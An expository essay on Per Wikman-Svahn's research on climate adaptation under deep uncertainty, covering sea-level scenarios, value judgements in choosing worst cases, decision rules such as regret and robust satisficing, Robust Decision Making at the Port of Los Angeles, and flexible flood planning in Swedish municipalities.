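# Per Wikman-Svahn on climate adaptation under deep uncertainty

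## What is unknown about future sea levels, and how scenarios describe it

Per Wikman-Svahn is a philosopher of risk at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. According to KTH's *He examines adaptations in society to climate change* (2021), he trained as an engineer, earned a doctorate in philosophy at KTH in 2012 with a thesis on the ethics of radiation risk, and then turned to climate change at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Since then he has studied how societies can adapt when nobody can predict how far the climate will change. He did most of this work with colleagues, who led several of the papers.

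Rising sea level is the example he and his co-authors use most often. The sea rises because water expands as it warms and because ice on land melts into the ocean. Whatever a coastal town builds in response has to last. Wikman-Svahn (2016), in *Principer för robusta beslut inför osäkra klimatförändringar*, cites lifetimes of 30 to 150 years for flood walls and more than a century for coastal land-use plans. Forecasts over such periods vary so widely that the usual way of planning, which starts from a prediction, becomes difficult.

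### Deep uncertainty and three descriptions of the future

This situation is called deep uncertainty. *A Value Sensitive Scenario Planning Method for Adaptation* (Wedin and Wikman-Svahn, 2021) uses a 2003 definition by Robert Lempert and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities of its key quantities, or the value of the possible outcomes. Any one of these is enough, so two parties who accept the same physics but disagree about how much a drowned salt marsh matters face deep uncertainty.

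Decision theorists speak of risk, in the narrow sense, when the decision-maker knows the probabilities, as with a fair die. Complete ignorance is the opposite extreme. Wikman-Svahn's *Hur ska vi förhålla oss till osäkerheterna i klimatprojektionerna* sets out a five-step scale between complete certainty and complete ignorance. In order of increasing uncertainty, its steps include futures with probabilities, a few plausible futures, a great many plausible futures, and an unknown future. Sea level is close to complete ignorance on this scale but does not reach it. Scientists know that the sea is rising and why, and Wikman-Svahn and Applegate (2014) point out in *Coupled Ethical-Epistemic Issues in Assessing and Managing Risks From Sea Level Rise* that scientists could say with high confidence that the rise by 2100 will be less than 80 metres. They do not agree on the probabilities of different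 amounts of rise below that limit.

The uncertainty comes mainly from two sources. One is how much greenhouse gas people will add to the atmosphere, which depends on technology, politics and economic growth. The other is how the climate will respond to a given amount of gas. Researchers introduce more uncertainty when they translate global results into regional ones, and regional ones into local effects. Wikman-Svahn gives the example of two climate models that differ even on whether precipitation in England, Germany and the Swedish region of Skåne will increase or decrease.

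He then takes from the engineer Holger Maier and colleagues a division into three ways of describing such a future:

- **One expected future.** The planner works from a best guess, such as a single figure for sea level in 2100, and in effect assumes that there is no uncertainty. Swedish planners have often worked in this way.
- **A probability distribution.** The planner knows the range of outcomes and the chance of each. Engineers describe river flows like this: a hundred-year flow has a 1 in 100 chance of being exceeded in any given year.
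- **Several plausible futures.** The planner has a set of scenarios, each a description of one possible future, and need not say how likely any of them is. The emissions paths of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, are of this kind.

Climate scientists often combine scenarios with probabilities. They assume the world follows one emissions path, then give a range of outcomes and its probability. They call the result a projection, and people often confuse it with a forecast because the two look similar.

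In theory, anyone can turn a set of projections into a single probability distribution. The chance of a rise above one metre is a weighted sum over the scenarios:

P(rise > 1 m) = Σ P(rise > 1 m | scenario) × P(scenario)

Projections estimate the first factor on the right. They do not provide the second, the probability of each scenario, and the answer depends heavily on it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of exceeding one metre is one in six on the highest emissions path and negligible on all the others. Giving the highest path a 10 per cent chance makes the overall probability 1 in 60, while giving it a 50 per cent chance makes it 1 in 12. Measurements of ice and ocean cannot settle which chance is right, because it depends partly on climate policies that people have yet to choose.

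One could ask experts for their subjective probabilities, but Wikman-Svahn thinks this is very hard to do well. He cites the risk analyst Granger Morgan to support a suspicion that many important public decisions rest on badly conducted expert judgements. He advises planners to avoid converting scenarios into probabilities where possible and to use decision methods that work with scenarios directly. This is a practical argument and does not show that probabilities for sea level are meaningless. A planner who trusted a particular panel of experts would still have some reason to consult it.

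### The sea-level figures

In its 2013 report, the IPCC gave 98 centimetres as the top of its "likely" range for the average global rise by 2100 on its highest emissions path. Some readers took this to mean that the worst case was one metre. The scientists who wrote the sea-level chapter then had to explain in the journal *Science* that the range did not include the worst case, and that there was roughly a one-third chance of a rise outside it. That third covers both ends of the range, so the chance of passing 98 centimetres is smaller than one in three. It also applies only if emissions follow the highest path, so those readers were also wrong to treat the projection as a forecast.

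Wikman-Svahn compares this figure with the highest values in the earlier IPCC reports and in a selection of influential studies. The IPCC's highest value was 110 centimetres in 1990, followed in later reports by 86, 88, 59 in 2007 (or 80, in a later restatement) and 98. The top values in the other studies are all at least as high as the IPCC's 1990 figure, ranging from 110 centimetres, from the Dutch Delta Commission in 2008, to 270 centimetres in a 2013 paper.

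The range from 59 to 270 centimetres is good evidence that the experts had not converged on an upper limit, but it is little help in judging how likely a rise of two and a half metres might be. Wikman-Svahn warns that the studies do not usually try to estimate a worst case, and that their highest values are hard to compare because they depend on differing assumptions. Some studies start from different emissions paths, and only some attach probabilities.

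Later assessments have not resolved the uncertainty. In 2021 the IPCC did not exclude a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 on a very high emissions path, though it had low confidence in that figure. Wikman-Svahn quotes the same report's statement that, with high emissions, a rise of more than 15 metres by 2300 "cannot be ruled out". Kopp and colleagues, in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, reviewed how regional bodies had interpreted earlier IPCC ranges and simplified them for practical use. Their findings influenced the 2021 report, which changed how the IPCC presented both the uncertainty scientists can quantify and the uncertainty they cannot, with the aim that others would keep both when adapting the projections for a particular region.

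Lipscomb and colleagues (2025) propose that a scientific claim should count as "actionable" only once a diverse group of experts judges the evidence strong enough to pass a confidence threshold. They argue that an influential study projecting rapid sea-level rise from the retreat of the Antarctic ice sheet did not qualify. Planners who accept such results too early may build the wrong things and have to reverse course, and they may lose patience with the science. This is a serious worry for anyone who asks planners to consider extremes, but it is a reason only to avoid treating a new high figure as established. A planner can still test a sea wall against three metres of sea-level rise without believing that it will happen.

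### Scenarios fixed in advance and scenarios built from weak points

So far, planners have received their scenarios from climate science, an approach called top-down analysis. Scientists produce global projections, others scale them down to a region, consultants work out what would flood, and the decision comes last. The IPCC's reports follow the same sequence, since one working group prepares projections that two others use. The Swedish government's 2007 inquiry into climate vulnerability also followed it.

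Bottom-up analysis begins with the decision. Planners first ask what they want to protect and at what water level the protection fails, and only then consult climate science about that level. Wikman-Svahn and Carlsson Kanyama (2021), in *Robusta beslutsstödsmetoder för klimatanpassning*, describe this as moving attention from what we do not know (how high the sea will be) to what we do know (the level above which a place floods, and the problems that causes). For a new housing district, planners might start from the access roads that must stay passable when the sea is high. The analysis then produces scenarios, which are combinations of conditions under which something fails.

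The planners of London's flood defences took this bottom-up approach. They first assessed the weaknesses of the existing Thames Barrier, then tested it against extreme climate scenarios to identify the water levels at which it would no longer be sufficient. They initially assumed a worst case of a 4.2-metre rise in the local high-water level, but lowered it to 2.7 metres after a more detailed expert assessment. Planners who work bottom-up still need climate science, but they can ask scientists a narrower question.

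Wikman-Svahn reports several difficulties that Lempert and Nidhi Kalra found with top-down analysis under great uncertainty. If the decision process can only handle a modest range, the people who prepare the figures are tempted to understate the uncertainty. If the parties have different expectations about the future, they end up arguing about the forecast before they have looked at the options. Scenarios made for general use may also fit the decision badly. Wikman-Svahn grants that top-down work is useful for finding out which parts of society are most exposed, and that it can also be used to find robust solutions, which perform acceptably over a wide range of futures. A common measure of robustness in top-down work is the share of the given scenarios in which a plan works.

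That measure has a weakness, because the share depends on which scenarios someone chose to include in the set. Several of the papers Wikman-Svahn wrote with Henrik Carlsen, a scenario researcher, are about how to choose scenarios.

The earliest of these papers, *Tailor-made scenario planning for local adaptation to climate change* (Carlsen, Dreborg and Wikman-Svahn, 2013), describes a method in which users help build the scenarios. Participants agree on a focal question, brainstorm the factors that could affect the answer, and arrange those factors and their possible states in a grid, from which they assemble whole futures. Carlsen and his colleagues tried the method in Swedish health care, tourism and water management, and found that it involved the local planning bodies in the work and gave them a structured way to think through consequences. But the scenarios dealt largely with social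 and economic factors that the planning body could itself strongly influence. This suggests that people who write their own scenarios may prefer futures they can do something about, which is a drawback if the purpose is to prepare for changes outside their control.

Computer models create the opposite problem because they produce far more scenarios than anyone can discuss. One response is to keep the scenarios in which the proposed policy fails, and another is to keep a set that differs as much as possible. Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) combined the two in a single optimisation procedure in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*. Using both criteria reduces the risk of selecting several versions of the same failure or missing it altogether. In *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*, Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues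 (2024) assessed the diversity of six global sets and found that they did relatively well, with a trade-off between covering the space of possible futures and including scenarios that repeat one another.

In *Transparent scenario development*, a short correspondence in *Nature Climate Change*, Carlsen, Klein and Wikman-Svahn (2017) argued that scenario builders should use newer techniques to strive for more neutrality. They were replying to an article which had argued that builders need to anticipate the political effects of their scenarios. The techniques include the analysis of diversity just described and cross-impact balance, in which the builders write down how each factor affects the others and keep only the combinations that are consistent with one another. Outsiders can inspect such a procedure more easily than a storyline written by a few experts.

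Wedin and Wikman-Svahn brought ethics into scenario planning by combining it with value sensitive design, an approach from information technology in which designers identify the values at stake in a product and try to build them in. Municipal and regional planners from southern Sweden, where the land is rising too slowly to offset sea-level rise, took part in five workshops. They asked which factors would matter most to a coastal municipality over the next 200 years. The researchers condensed the answers into thirteen external factors, from which the group built five scenarios. The participants then named the values they wanted to protect, which ranged from justice to working sewerage, and discussed how each scenario would affect them.

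For the scenarios with the greatest rise, the planners thought that walls would not be enough and that retreat from the coast was unavoidable. They expected the conflict between economic and environmental values to sharpen if resources became scarce, and they suspected that a slow rise would tempt local politicians to put off large decisions. The authors acknowledge that the exercise is weak evidence about what Swedish society values, because the group was small, they recruited it through their own contacts, and they assumed that people's values would stay roughly the same for two centuries. The method also provides no guidance on what to do when two values conflict.

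### Why choosing a worst case involves values

Scenario methods that don't use probabilities put more weight on the extremes. The abstract of Wikman-Svahn's May 2021 talk, in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Values in Science Workshop Schedule*, says that under deep uncertainty planners need less information about what is likely, but worst-case scenarios become more critical. Wikman-Svahn holds that deciding what the worst case is cannot be a purely scientific decision.

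The argument goes back to the American philosopher Richard Rudner, who published it in 1953. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but no evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so they must judge when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Wikman-Svahn, in *Why Philosophy-of-Science Is Important When Assessing the Outlook for the Ice Sheets*, illustrates this with two hypotheses, that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and that a batch of pencils has no defects. The drug hypothesis requires better evidence because a mistake about it would be worse. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, inductive risk.

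Applied to the worst case for sea level, the argument runs roughly as follows:

The highest physically possible sea level is far too high to plan for, so anyone who states a worst case has to choose a lower level.

Premise 2: If the cut-off is too low, planners become overconfident and people build where the water will come.

Premise 3: If the cut-off is too high, towns waste money on protection they never need.

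How to weigh these two errors depends on what the wall protects and who pays for it, and evidence about ice sheets cannot settle the question.

Conclusion: The choice of a worst case includes a value judgement.

The stakes can be large. Wikman-Svahn and Applegate show a case in which the choices behind a sea-level projection turn a 1-in-1,000 flood into a 1-in-10 flood, a hundredfold change in the risk. They also use a model that the Dutch mathematician David van Dantzig published in 1956 for finding the cheapest safe height of a dike. If a town raises its dike by X metres, its total cost is the expected flood losses plus the cost of building:

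Cost = 100 · p₀ · e^(−aX) · V / d + I₀ + kX

Here p₀ is the yearly chance of a flood at the present height, a measures how fast that chance falls as the dike rises, V is the value of what lies behind it, d is the discount rate in per cent, and I₀ and k are the fixed cost and the cost per metre. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best height:

X* = (1/a) · ln(100 · a · p₀ · V / (k · d))

Both kinds of judgement enter this formula. A sea-level rise of h metres multiplies p₀ by e^(ah), which adds exactly h metres to the best dike height, so any choice that shifts the projection changes the dike height by the same amount. Halving the discount rate, which means giving more weight to losses in the distant future, adds (ln 2)/a metres. The discount rate is plainly an ethical matter, but the sea-level figure looks like pure science, so its users are less likely to ask what went into it.

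According to Wikman-Svahn, Bayesians, who treat belief as a matter of degree, object that scientists need not accept or reject anything. In their view, scientists can report how uncertain each outcome is and leave elected decision-makers to judge which errors are tolerable.

He replies that reporting uncertainty involves the same kind of choice. In 2013 the IPCC chose to give a "likely" range for sea-level rise. It could instead have said that the rise was very likely to be less than 2 metres, or virtually certain to be less than 10, which would have given planners a very different impression. In theory it could have made a statement at every level of confidence, but it had limited time, money and space, and its readers had limited attention. In 2007 the IPCC declined to give any upper bound, an omission that decision-makers may also misread. The choice of models raises the same issue. In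 2013 the IPCC gave low confidence to a family of statistical models whose projections ran up to twice as high as those of models built on physical processes, because scientists had not agreed on whether the statistical models were reliable. Wikman-Svahn and Applegate regard the decision to report only what is well established as a social value judgement, since it puts avoiding scientific error ahead of other aims.

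The reply seems right that no one can summarise sea-level research without deciding what readers most need to know. But a scientist who decides to report a 2-metre bound as well as a "likely" range has not changed any estimate of how probable 2 metres is. The objector could accept that values affect what scientists report in this way. The choice of models is a harder case for the objector, because it changes the estimate itself. Yet doubt about a model's reliability is a scientific reason for setting it aside, even when doing so has political consequences.

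The two sides may not disagree much in practice. Wikman-Svahn and Applegate recommend that scientists make their value judgements explicit, try to cover the full range of uncertainty, and leave the judgements open to the user wherever they can. An objector could accept all of this. The two sides would still disagree when a judgement cannot be left open because a planner needs a single number soon. Wikman-Svahn would have the scientist ask what the number is for, and a hospital might then get a higher worst-case estimate than a car park. Lipscomb and colleagues propose that a panel of experts first ask whether the evidence is strong enough for anyone to act on. By Rudner's argument, the panel's threshold also depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

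## How to choose when probabilities are not agreed

A planner who has settled on a plausible range for sea-level rise still has to decide what to build, and that choice depends on how the planner compares outcomes across the range. Decision theorists have proposed many rules for making this comparison. An invented example shows how much the resulting choices can differ even when everyone accepts the same figures.

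### Four rules and one sea wall

A town can build a low, middle or high sea wall, and it considers three amounts of sea-level rise. The costs below, in millions, are flood damage plus any spending above the price of the low wall.

| Wall | 0.5 m rise | 1 m rise | 2 m rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Middle | 15 | 15 | 75 |
| High | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The standard rule is to minimise expected cost, which is found by multiplying the cost at each rise by the probability of that rise and adding the results. With probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the low wall has an expected cost of 12.5, the middle wall 18 and the high wall 60, so the town should build the low wall. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the low wall has an expected cost of 29 and the middle wall 27, so the town should build the middle one. Two competent experts could disagree in this way, and the town would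 then need some way to choose between them.

The town could instead ignore probabilities and choose the option with the lowest worst-case cost. The worst-case costs are 100, 75 and 60 million, so the high wall is best, although the town would then pay 60 million even if the sea rose by only half a metre. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Making climate decisions*, discuss a related rule that compares options by their lowest expected value over a set of probabilities. They call it "arguably much too cautious" because it ignores every expected value except the lowest.

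A less pessimistic rule is to minimise the largest regret. Regret is the extra cost of a wall compared with the best wall for the rise that happens. If the sea rises by 1 metre, the middle wall is best, at a cost of 15. The low wall costs 30, so its regret is 15. Across all the possible rises, the largest regret is 40 for the low wall, 15 for the middle wall and 60 for the high wall, so the rule leads to the middle wall.

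Finally, the town could set a limit on acceptable cost and count the futures in which each wall stays within it. At a limit of 20, the middle wall passes in two futures, the low wall in one and the high wall in none. At a limit of 60, the high wall passes in all three and the others in two. At a limit of 10, only the low wall passes in any future. Any of the three walls can therefore come out best, depending on the limit.

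Counting acceptable futures is a simple form of what decision analysts call robust satisficing. "Satisficing" means accepting an outcome that is good enough instead of seeking the best one. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) defend robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice. They recommend deciding what outcome would be good enough, then looking for the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances. They think people who try to maximise expected value under severe uncertainty may be deceiving themselves.

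Sometimes the parties can rule out an option without agreeing on exact probabilities. In the example, the high wall has a lower expected cost than the middle wall only if the chance of a 2-metre rise is above 75 per cent. If nobody in the town thinks the chance is that high, everyone expects the high wall to cost more than the middle wall. Bradley and Steele report wide agreement that it is irrational to choose an option that does worse than some other option on every probability assignment still under consideration. So if the cost figures reflect how bad each outcome would be, the town should reject the high wall, even though its worst-case cost is the lowest.

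### Principles that come before the calculation

Wikman-Svahn did not defend any one of these rules in his 2016 report. He reviewed the literature on robust methods for climate adaptation and drew three principles from it:

1. Embrace uncertainty. Start from the uncertainty that actually exists and choose a method that can handle it.
2. Start with the decision, as in bottom-up analysis.
3. Look for robust solutions, and be open to new kinds of solution.

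He adds that a planner who follows them may still end up with a plan that is not robust, and that one can judge this only afterwards.

In a 2023 seminar, Wikman-Svahn recommended two simpler steps before using the special methods. He said planners should treat expert reports critically, as the start of an analysis, and remove weak points through design where they can. For the second step, he recommends three old engineering principles that do not require exact forecasts or probabilities. Inherent safety means building a system so that its failure does little harm. A safety margin is spare capacity, and his example is a ship with enough lifeboats. Independent barriers are several protections that do not all fail from the same cause. A coastal town might apply these principles by keeping homes off its lowest land, building its sea wall higher than the calculations require, and raising its electrical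 equipment so that a breach does not also cut the power.

He also warns against the "tuxedo fallacy", which is treating real uncertainties as if they were casino games with known odds. The engineering principles avoid that mistake, but they do not specify how much to spend on safety. Lifeboats are cheap compared with a ship, but raising a harbour is expensive, and its owner will want to know whether the money would be better spent elsewhere.

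### Robust Decision Making at the Port of Los Angeles

Wikman-Svahn studied a question of this kind with Ryan Sriver, Robert Lempert and Klaus Keller in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (2018). They used Robust Decision Making (RDM), which Lempert and others developed at RAND. Analysts who use RDM test a proposed decision over many simulated futures, find the futures in which it fails, and only then ask how likely those futures are.

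The port has twenty container terminals. Their edges are about 3.7 metres above mean sea level, and high-voltage cables run beneath the floor at 2.8 metres. In about a century of records, the water has never risen more than roughly 1.5 metres above its mean, so the port would consider sea-level rise only during a major upgrade, when hardening a terminal costs least. The researchers asked whether the port should spend an extra 1 per cent of the cost of an upgrade in 2020 to make a terminal practically invulnerable. They chose 1 per cent as the high end of what the port might reasonably spend.

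If the port does not harden the terminal and flooding later becomes too frequent, it has to upgrade early and write off a structure that still has value. The saving from hardening, as a fraction of the upgrade cost, is then:

Saving = e^(−dt) · (L − t)/L − 0.01

Here L is the lifetime of the terminal in years, t is the number of years until flooding forces the early upgrade, and d is the discount rate, which the authors set at 5 per cent a year. The fraction (L − t)/L is the share of the terminal's value that the port would lose, and the exponential converts that loss into today's money. If flooding never forces an early upgrade, the port has lost the 1 per cent.

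For a terminal that would last 80 years, hardening saves 5.8 per cent of the upgrade cost if flooding forces an upgrade after 40 years, but loses 0.6 per cent if flooding forces it after 70 years. Hardening breaks even if the upgrade comes after about 62 years.

Nobody knows t, which depends on the sea, the storms and the port's tolerance for flooding. The authors sorted these uncertainties by how confident they were in the evidence. For familiar processes, such as the expansion of warming water, they fitted a curve to past sea levels and used ordinary probabilities. They treated five other quantities as deeply uncertain and gave them only ranges: the speed of a possible abrupt rise from melting land ice, the year it would begin, the size of short-term surges, the lifetime of the terminal (30 to 100 years), and the yearly chance of flooding that the port would tolerate (5 to 50 per cent).

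They then drew 500 combinations spread evenly over these ranges. For each one, they averaged the saving over 700 equally likely versions of the familiar part of the rise. Hardening paid for itself in 173 of the 500 cases, and in a few it saved up to twenty times its cost. They chose the cases to cover the ranges, not to match how likely each combination is, so the result does not mean that hardening has a 35 per cent chance of paying off.

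The next step, scenario discovery, uses an algorithm to search for a short description of the cases in which hardening pays. It found three conditions:

- Melting ice adds to the sea early and fast, which together with the familiar processes implies a rise of roughly 2 metres by 2100.
- The terminal stays in use for more than 50 years.
- Short-term surges become larger, with a measure of their spread rising from 517 to at least 533 millimetres.

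Of the 113 cases that met all three conditions, 109 favoured hardening. The description is accurate where it applies, but it leaves out 64 other cases that favoured hardening without meeting all three conditions. The port's tolerance for flooding mattered little.

The authors then calculated how probable this scenario would have to be for hardening to break even. If p is its probability, the port should harden when:

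p · (average saving inside the scenario) + (1 − p) · (average saving outside it) ≥ 0

The lowest p that satisfies this is about 7 per cent, because the average saving inside the scenario is about thirteen times the average loss outside it.

The authors waited until this point to ask how likely the scenario was. They estimated the chance of the sea-level condition at 14 per cent from physical limits on how fast glaciers can move, and at 16 per cent from official Californian guidance. Both figures are above the 7 per cent threshold, but they cover only one of the three conditions. For the whole scenario to reach the threshold, the port would have to give the other two conditions a probability of about 67 per cent each. The port had never kept a terminal for more than 50 years, and the surge condition was at the high end of the scientific evidence. The authors concluded that the port might reasonably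 decline to harden this terminal, even at 1 per cent of the upgrade cost.

This last step multiplies the three probabilities as if the conditions were independent. If strong warming brought both faster ice loss and larger surges, the scenario's probability would be higher than the product, and the port would have a somewhat better case for hardening.

The answer also differs between structures. An earlier version of the study, *Characterizing Uncertain Sea Level Rise Projections to Support Investment Decisions* (Lempert, Sriver and Keller, 2012), examined four of the port's facilities and found that hardening deserved serious consideration at one. At the other three, hardening would have had to cost 5 to 250 times less than the current estimates.

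### What RDM added, and where probabilities came back

Sriver and colleagues also ran a conventional analysis in which they gave a probability distribution to every uncertain quantity except the terminal's lifetime, which they varied. The chance that hardening would pay for itself was below about 1 per cent for lifetimes up to 50 years and at most 16 per cent even for a lifetime of a century, so the advice was again not to harden.

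So RDM did not lead to a better decision in this case, but it showed the port more clearly that the decision depended on ice, surges and the life of the terminal, and that the evidence on all three was weak. Someone who distrusted the 14 to 16 per cent estimate could substitute another figure and compare the result with the threshold. A conventional analyst could also have found the most influential quantities, as the paper acknowledges, but a single expected cost would not have shown which inputs were well supported and which were little more than guesses.

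The port is also a mild test, since in this model it could lose at most about a fifth of the cost of an upgrade by not hardening. According to Sriver and colleagues, earlier studies found that RDM and conventional analysis can recommend considerably different strategies when deep uncertainty is large and affects outcomes the decision-maker cares about.

RDM still needed probabilities. The 7 per cent threshold uses averages that give equal weight to every simulated case inside the scenario, and likewise to every case outside it. The authors call the threshold a lower bound because it would rise if cases with very large savings were less likely than those with small ones. This is right for cases inside the scenario, but the threshold would fall if the 64 favourable cases outside it were more likely than their neighbours. The equal weights are therefore a substantive assumption about likelihood,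 although the authors did not intend their sample to imply one.

Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, explains why this happens. In his account, RDM mainly helps people structure a decision and does not supply a complete rule for making it. Dividing the future into a few broad scenarios means experts have to estimate fewer probabilities, but each scenario then contains very different outcomes, and someone has to decide how to average them. At the port, a single scenario included both small savings and savings of twenty times the cost. Helgeson also notes that the scenarios are built around one favoured option, which can make it harder to compare the others fairly. Analysts can reduce this bias by repeating the exercise around a different option.

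The philosopher John Broome instead advises people with weak evidence to "stick with expected value theory" and do their best with the probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) write in *Tough enough?* that this advice worries defenders of RDM because a policy that is best under someone's best-guess probabilities may be catastrophic under others that the evidence also allows. The worry is strongest when a wrong guess could be ruinous, and weaker in the port's case, where both possible mistakes were affordable.

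Yet Mogensen and Thorstad find that robustness may depend on hidden probabilities. An influential 1972 paper in operations research defined the robustness of a first step as the share of acceptable long-run outcomes that it leaves open. The paper noted that this is equivalent to treating all the outcomes as equally likely and asking only whether each is acceptable. Similarly, the middle sea wall stays within a cost limit of 20 in two of the three futures, so if the futures are equally likely, its chance of an acceptable cost is also two in three.

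Lempert has named another rule, Martin Starr's domain criterion, as an inspiration for RDM. Starr proposed considering every possible assignment of probabilities and choosing the option that is best on the largest share of them. For the sea wall, the middle option has the lowest expected cost on three quarters of all assignments, the low wall on three sixteenths and the high wall on one sixteenth. The rule avoids choosing a single assignment, but it gives equal weight to all of them, including those that no expert would defend.

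Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection may have an answer. They also suggest that approval voting might offer a reason to prefer good-enough outcomes to the best ones. In approval voting, voters may approve as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. If each future is like a voter who approves every option with an acceptable result, robust satisficing may share some of the virtues claimed for approval voting. The analogy is helpful, but there is a moral reason to count voters equally and no such reason to count a 2-metre rise equally with a half-metre one.

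### Which kind of robustness?

Researchers also disagree about how to measure robustness. Wikman-Svahn describes measuring it by the share of scenarios in which a plan works or, as is common in bottom-up work, by how far conditions can change before the plan stops working. Other researchers use regret. As the sea wall example shows, two reasonable measures can lead to different choices of wall.

In *Is robustness really robust?*, Giuliani and Castelletti (2016) simulated how the operator of Lake Como in Italy would balance irrigation against flood control under a range of climate scenarios. The system's performance varied considerably with the definition of robustness. When the definition did not match the operator's real attitude, the simulation incorrectly predicted the operator's future decisions and generally underestimated the system's performance. Giuliani and Castelletti recommend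 treating the definition as another uncertain quantity in the analysis.

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, tried to explain when different measures of robustness will rank the options in the same order. They tested their framework on Adelaide's water supply, a regulated Italian lake and flood protection on a hypothetical stretch of the Rhine, and the results supported it. Choosing a measure is still difficult. Sangiorgio and Castelletti (2025), in *Solving the robustness puzzle*, studied how the measure, the scenarios and the method of searching for solutions jointly affect water management. They argue that the measure and the search method should be chosen to fit the purpose.

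The risk researcher Terje Aven, whom Wikman-Svahn cites, is more cautious. He argues that no definition of robustness is obviously better or more natural than the others, so planners should be careful about drawing conclusions from a single analysis and should always include a stage for critical reflection. This seems right, but it does not make the choice arbitrary. Minimising the worst cost suits a town that could not recover from a flood, while a town that could repair the damage has more reason to look at expected cost. Choosing a measure involves a value judgement, as choosing a worst case does, and planners should be able to explain that judgement to the people who will live behind the wall.

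### The costs of analysis and of waiting

Wikman-Svahn cites a 2014 review of economic methods for adaptation, which found that robust methods often require considerable resources, expertise and numerical data. At the port, the computing took only a few minutes with a spreadsheet on a laptop. Judgement was the larger burden, because the analysts had to decide what each piece of climate science implied and how far to trust it.

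Some researchers recommend lighter versions, and Wikman-Svahn suggests that his three principles could be the basis of one. In the seminar he quoted the RAND analyst Steven Popper's remark that, for such problems, "any job worth doing is worth doing superficially." But he also sees a risk in lighter versions, because people may resist changing how they plan, and an established method can support whoever is asking for the change.

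Governments have used the full method. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) lists a study of the Colorado River Basin by the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states, and Costa Rica's evaluation of its pledge under the Paris Agreement. These cases show that RDM is workable in large public decisions, but it is too early to tell whether it leads to better outcomes, because the results will take decades to appear. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that existing evaluations measure how decision-makers use and perceive the tools.

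Bradley and Steele consider whether waiting is a cheaper way to deal with uncertainty. They imagine a town that must choose between a cheap low wall and an expensive high one. If the town can build the low wall now and raise it later at no extra cost, it clearly should, since it loses nothing and may learn more in the meantime. But they warn that in many cases the chance to postpone without loss is "simply a mirage", because circumstances change and options disappear. If the town allows houses on the strip of land that a wider wall would need, it may no longer be able to raise the wall when the sea rises.

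## Static and flexible flood protection in Swedish planning

Wikman-Svahn and Carlsson Kanyama distinguish static from flexible robust solutions because a town that can safely postpone part of its flood protection does not have to decide the final height of its flood wall today. A static solution is a measure that a town takes once and that works whatever happens, such as building critical infrastructure on higher ground. A flexible solution is a plan to add or change measures later. For example, the town might build an embankment that it can raise, or plan to change the use of an apartment block's ground floor if the sea rises.

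A flexible plan needs trigger points, which are measured levels at which the next step begins. Each must leave enough time for the work. If a new barrier takes 20 years to plan and build, and the sea could rise by 15 millimetres a year in that time, a town must start while the sea is at least 30 centimetres below the level at which its present protection fails.

Three factors favour one kind of solution or the other:

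- **The size of the uncertainty.** A static solution has to cover the whole range at once. Protection against 2 to 3 metres of rise by 2100 is often very expensive and politically contentious, as Metzger, Carlsson Kanyama and colleagues (2021), in *The flexibility gamble*, point out.
- **The ease of change.** A town can raise an embankment if it has kept the land beside it free. It cannot easily raise the foundations of an apartment block.
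- **The speed of response.** Flexibility helps only if people can act faster than the danger grows.

London's plan for the Thames estuary is a well-known flexible plan. It relies on monitoring and leaves larger measures for later. The planners first put their extreme case at 4.2 metres and later lowered it by 1.5 metres. If London had immediately built for the first figure, it would have paid for protection that the planners later thought unnecessary.

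### Planning for a single level

Swedish municipalities decide where people may build, so most flood planning happens locally. Municipalities are also responsible for schools, elderly care, rescue services and the water supply, as Wikman-Svahn and Carlsson Kanyama point out, so a flood could disrupt much of their work.

From 2015 to 2021, the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency funded a research programme on whether robust methods could improve this planning. Annika Carlsson Kanyama led it at first, and Wikman-Svahn took over towards the end. In a 2019 study, the two of them and Karin Mossberg Sonnek examined five cases of planning for sea-level rise, using 60 documents and interviews with 22 people. Each municipality planned for a single level of global rise by 2100, usually about one metre, taken from national authorities. The few protective measures they had chosen were mostly static, and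 many planners regarded the rise as a distant problem or no problem at all.

Stockholm county, for example, advises against foundations lower than 2.7 metres, according to Carstens, Mossberg Sonnek and colleagues (2019) in *Insights from Testing a Modified Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways Approach*. This figure includes 1.8 metres for future high water and 0.9 metres for local effects and uncertainty in the climate projections. A builder can apply the rule without understanding ice sheets, but it doesn't cover what to do if the sea rises further than the county expects.

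### Workshops in three municipalities

Carstens and colleagues, including Wikman-Svahn, then tested a simplified flexible method in Danderyd, Söderhamn and Gävle. All three municipalities are on the Baltic coast and were planning housing near the water. The sites ranged from 0.02 square kilometres in Danderyd to 45 square kilometres in Söderhamn. In each municipality, five to eight officials attended three six-hour workshops run by two to four researchers.

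In the first workshop, the officials agreed on a planning question, what would count as success, and which events they wanted to avoid. In the second, they decided how often they could tolerate each event, choosing from once in 10, 50, 100 or 1,000 years. They also listed vulnerable objects, such as roads and pumping stations. The researchers could then calculate how far the sea could rise before the risk to each object became unacceptable:

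Margin = height of the object − water level at the tolerated frequency

The officials suggested measures that would increase this margin. Before the third workshop, the researchers mapped possible sequences of these measures. The horizontal axis showed sea-level rise from 0 to 5 metres, so the maps did not depend on when the sea would reach a given level. The officials compared the costs and side effects of several sequences and chose one.

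The Danderyd group, planning to 2150, wanted to protect new housing against a sea-level rise of 3 metres. It chose to build foundations 3 metres above the present sea level, enough for a rise of 1.8 metres, and to add an embankment if the sea rose further. The other two groups relied mainly on static measures.

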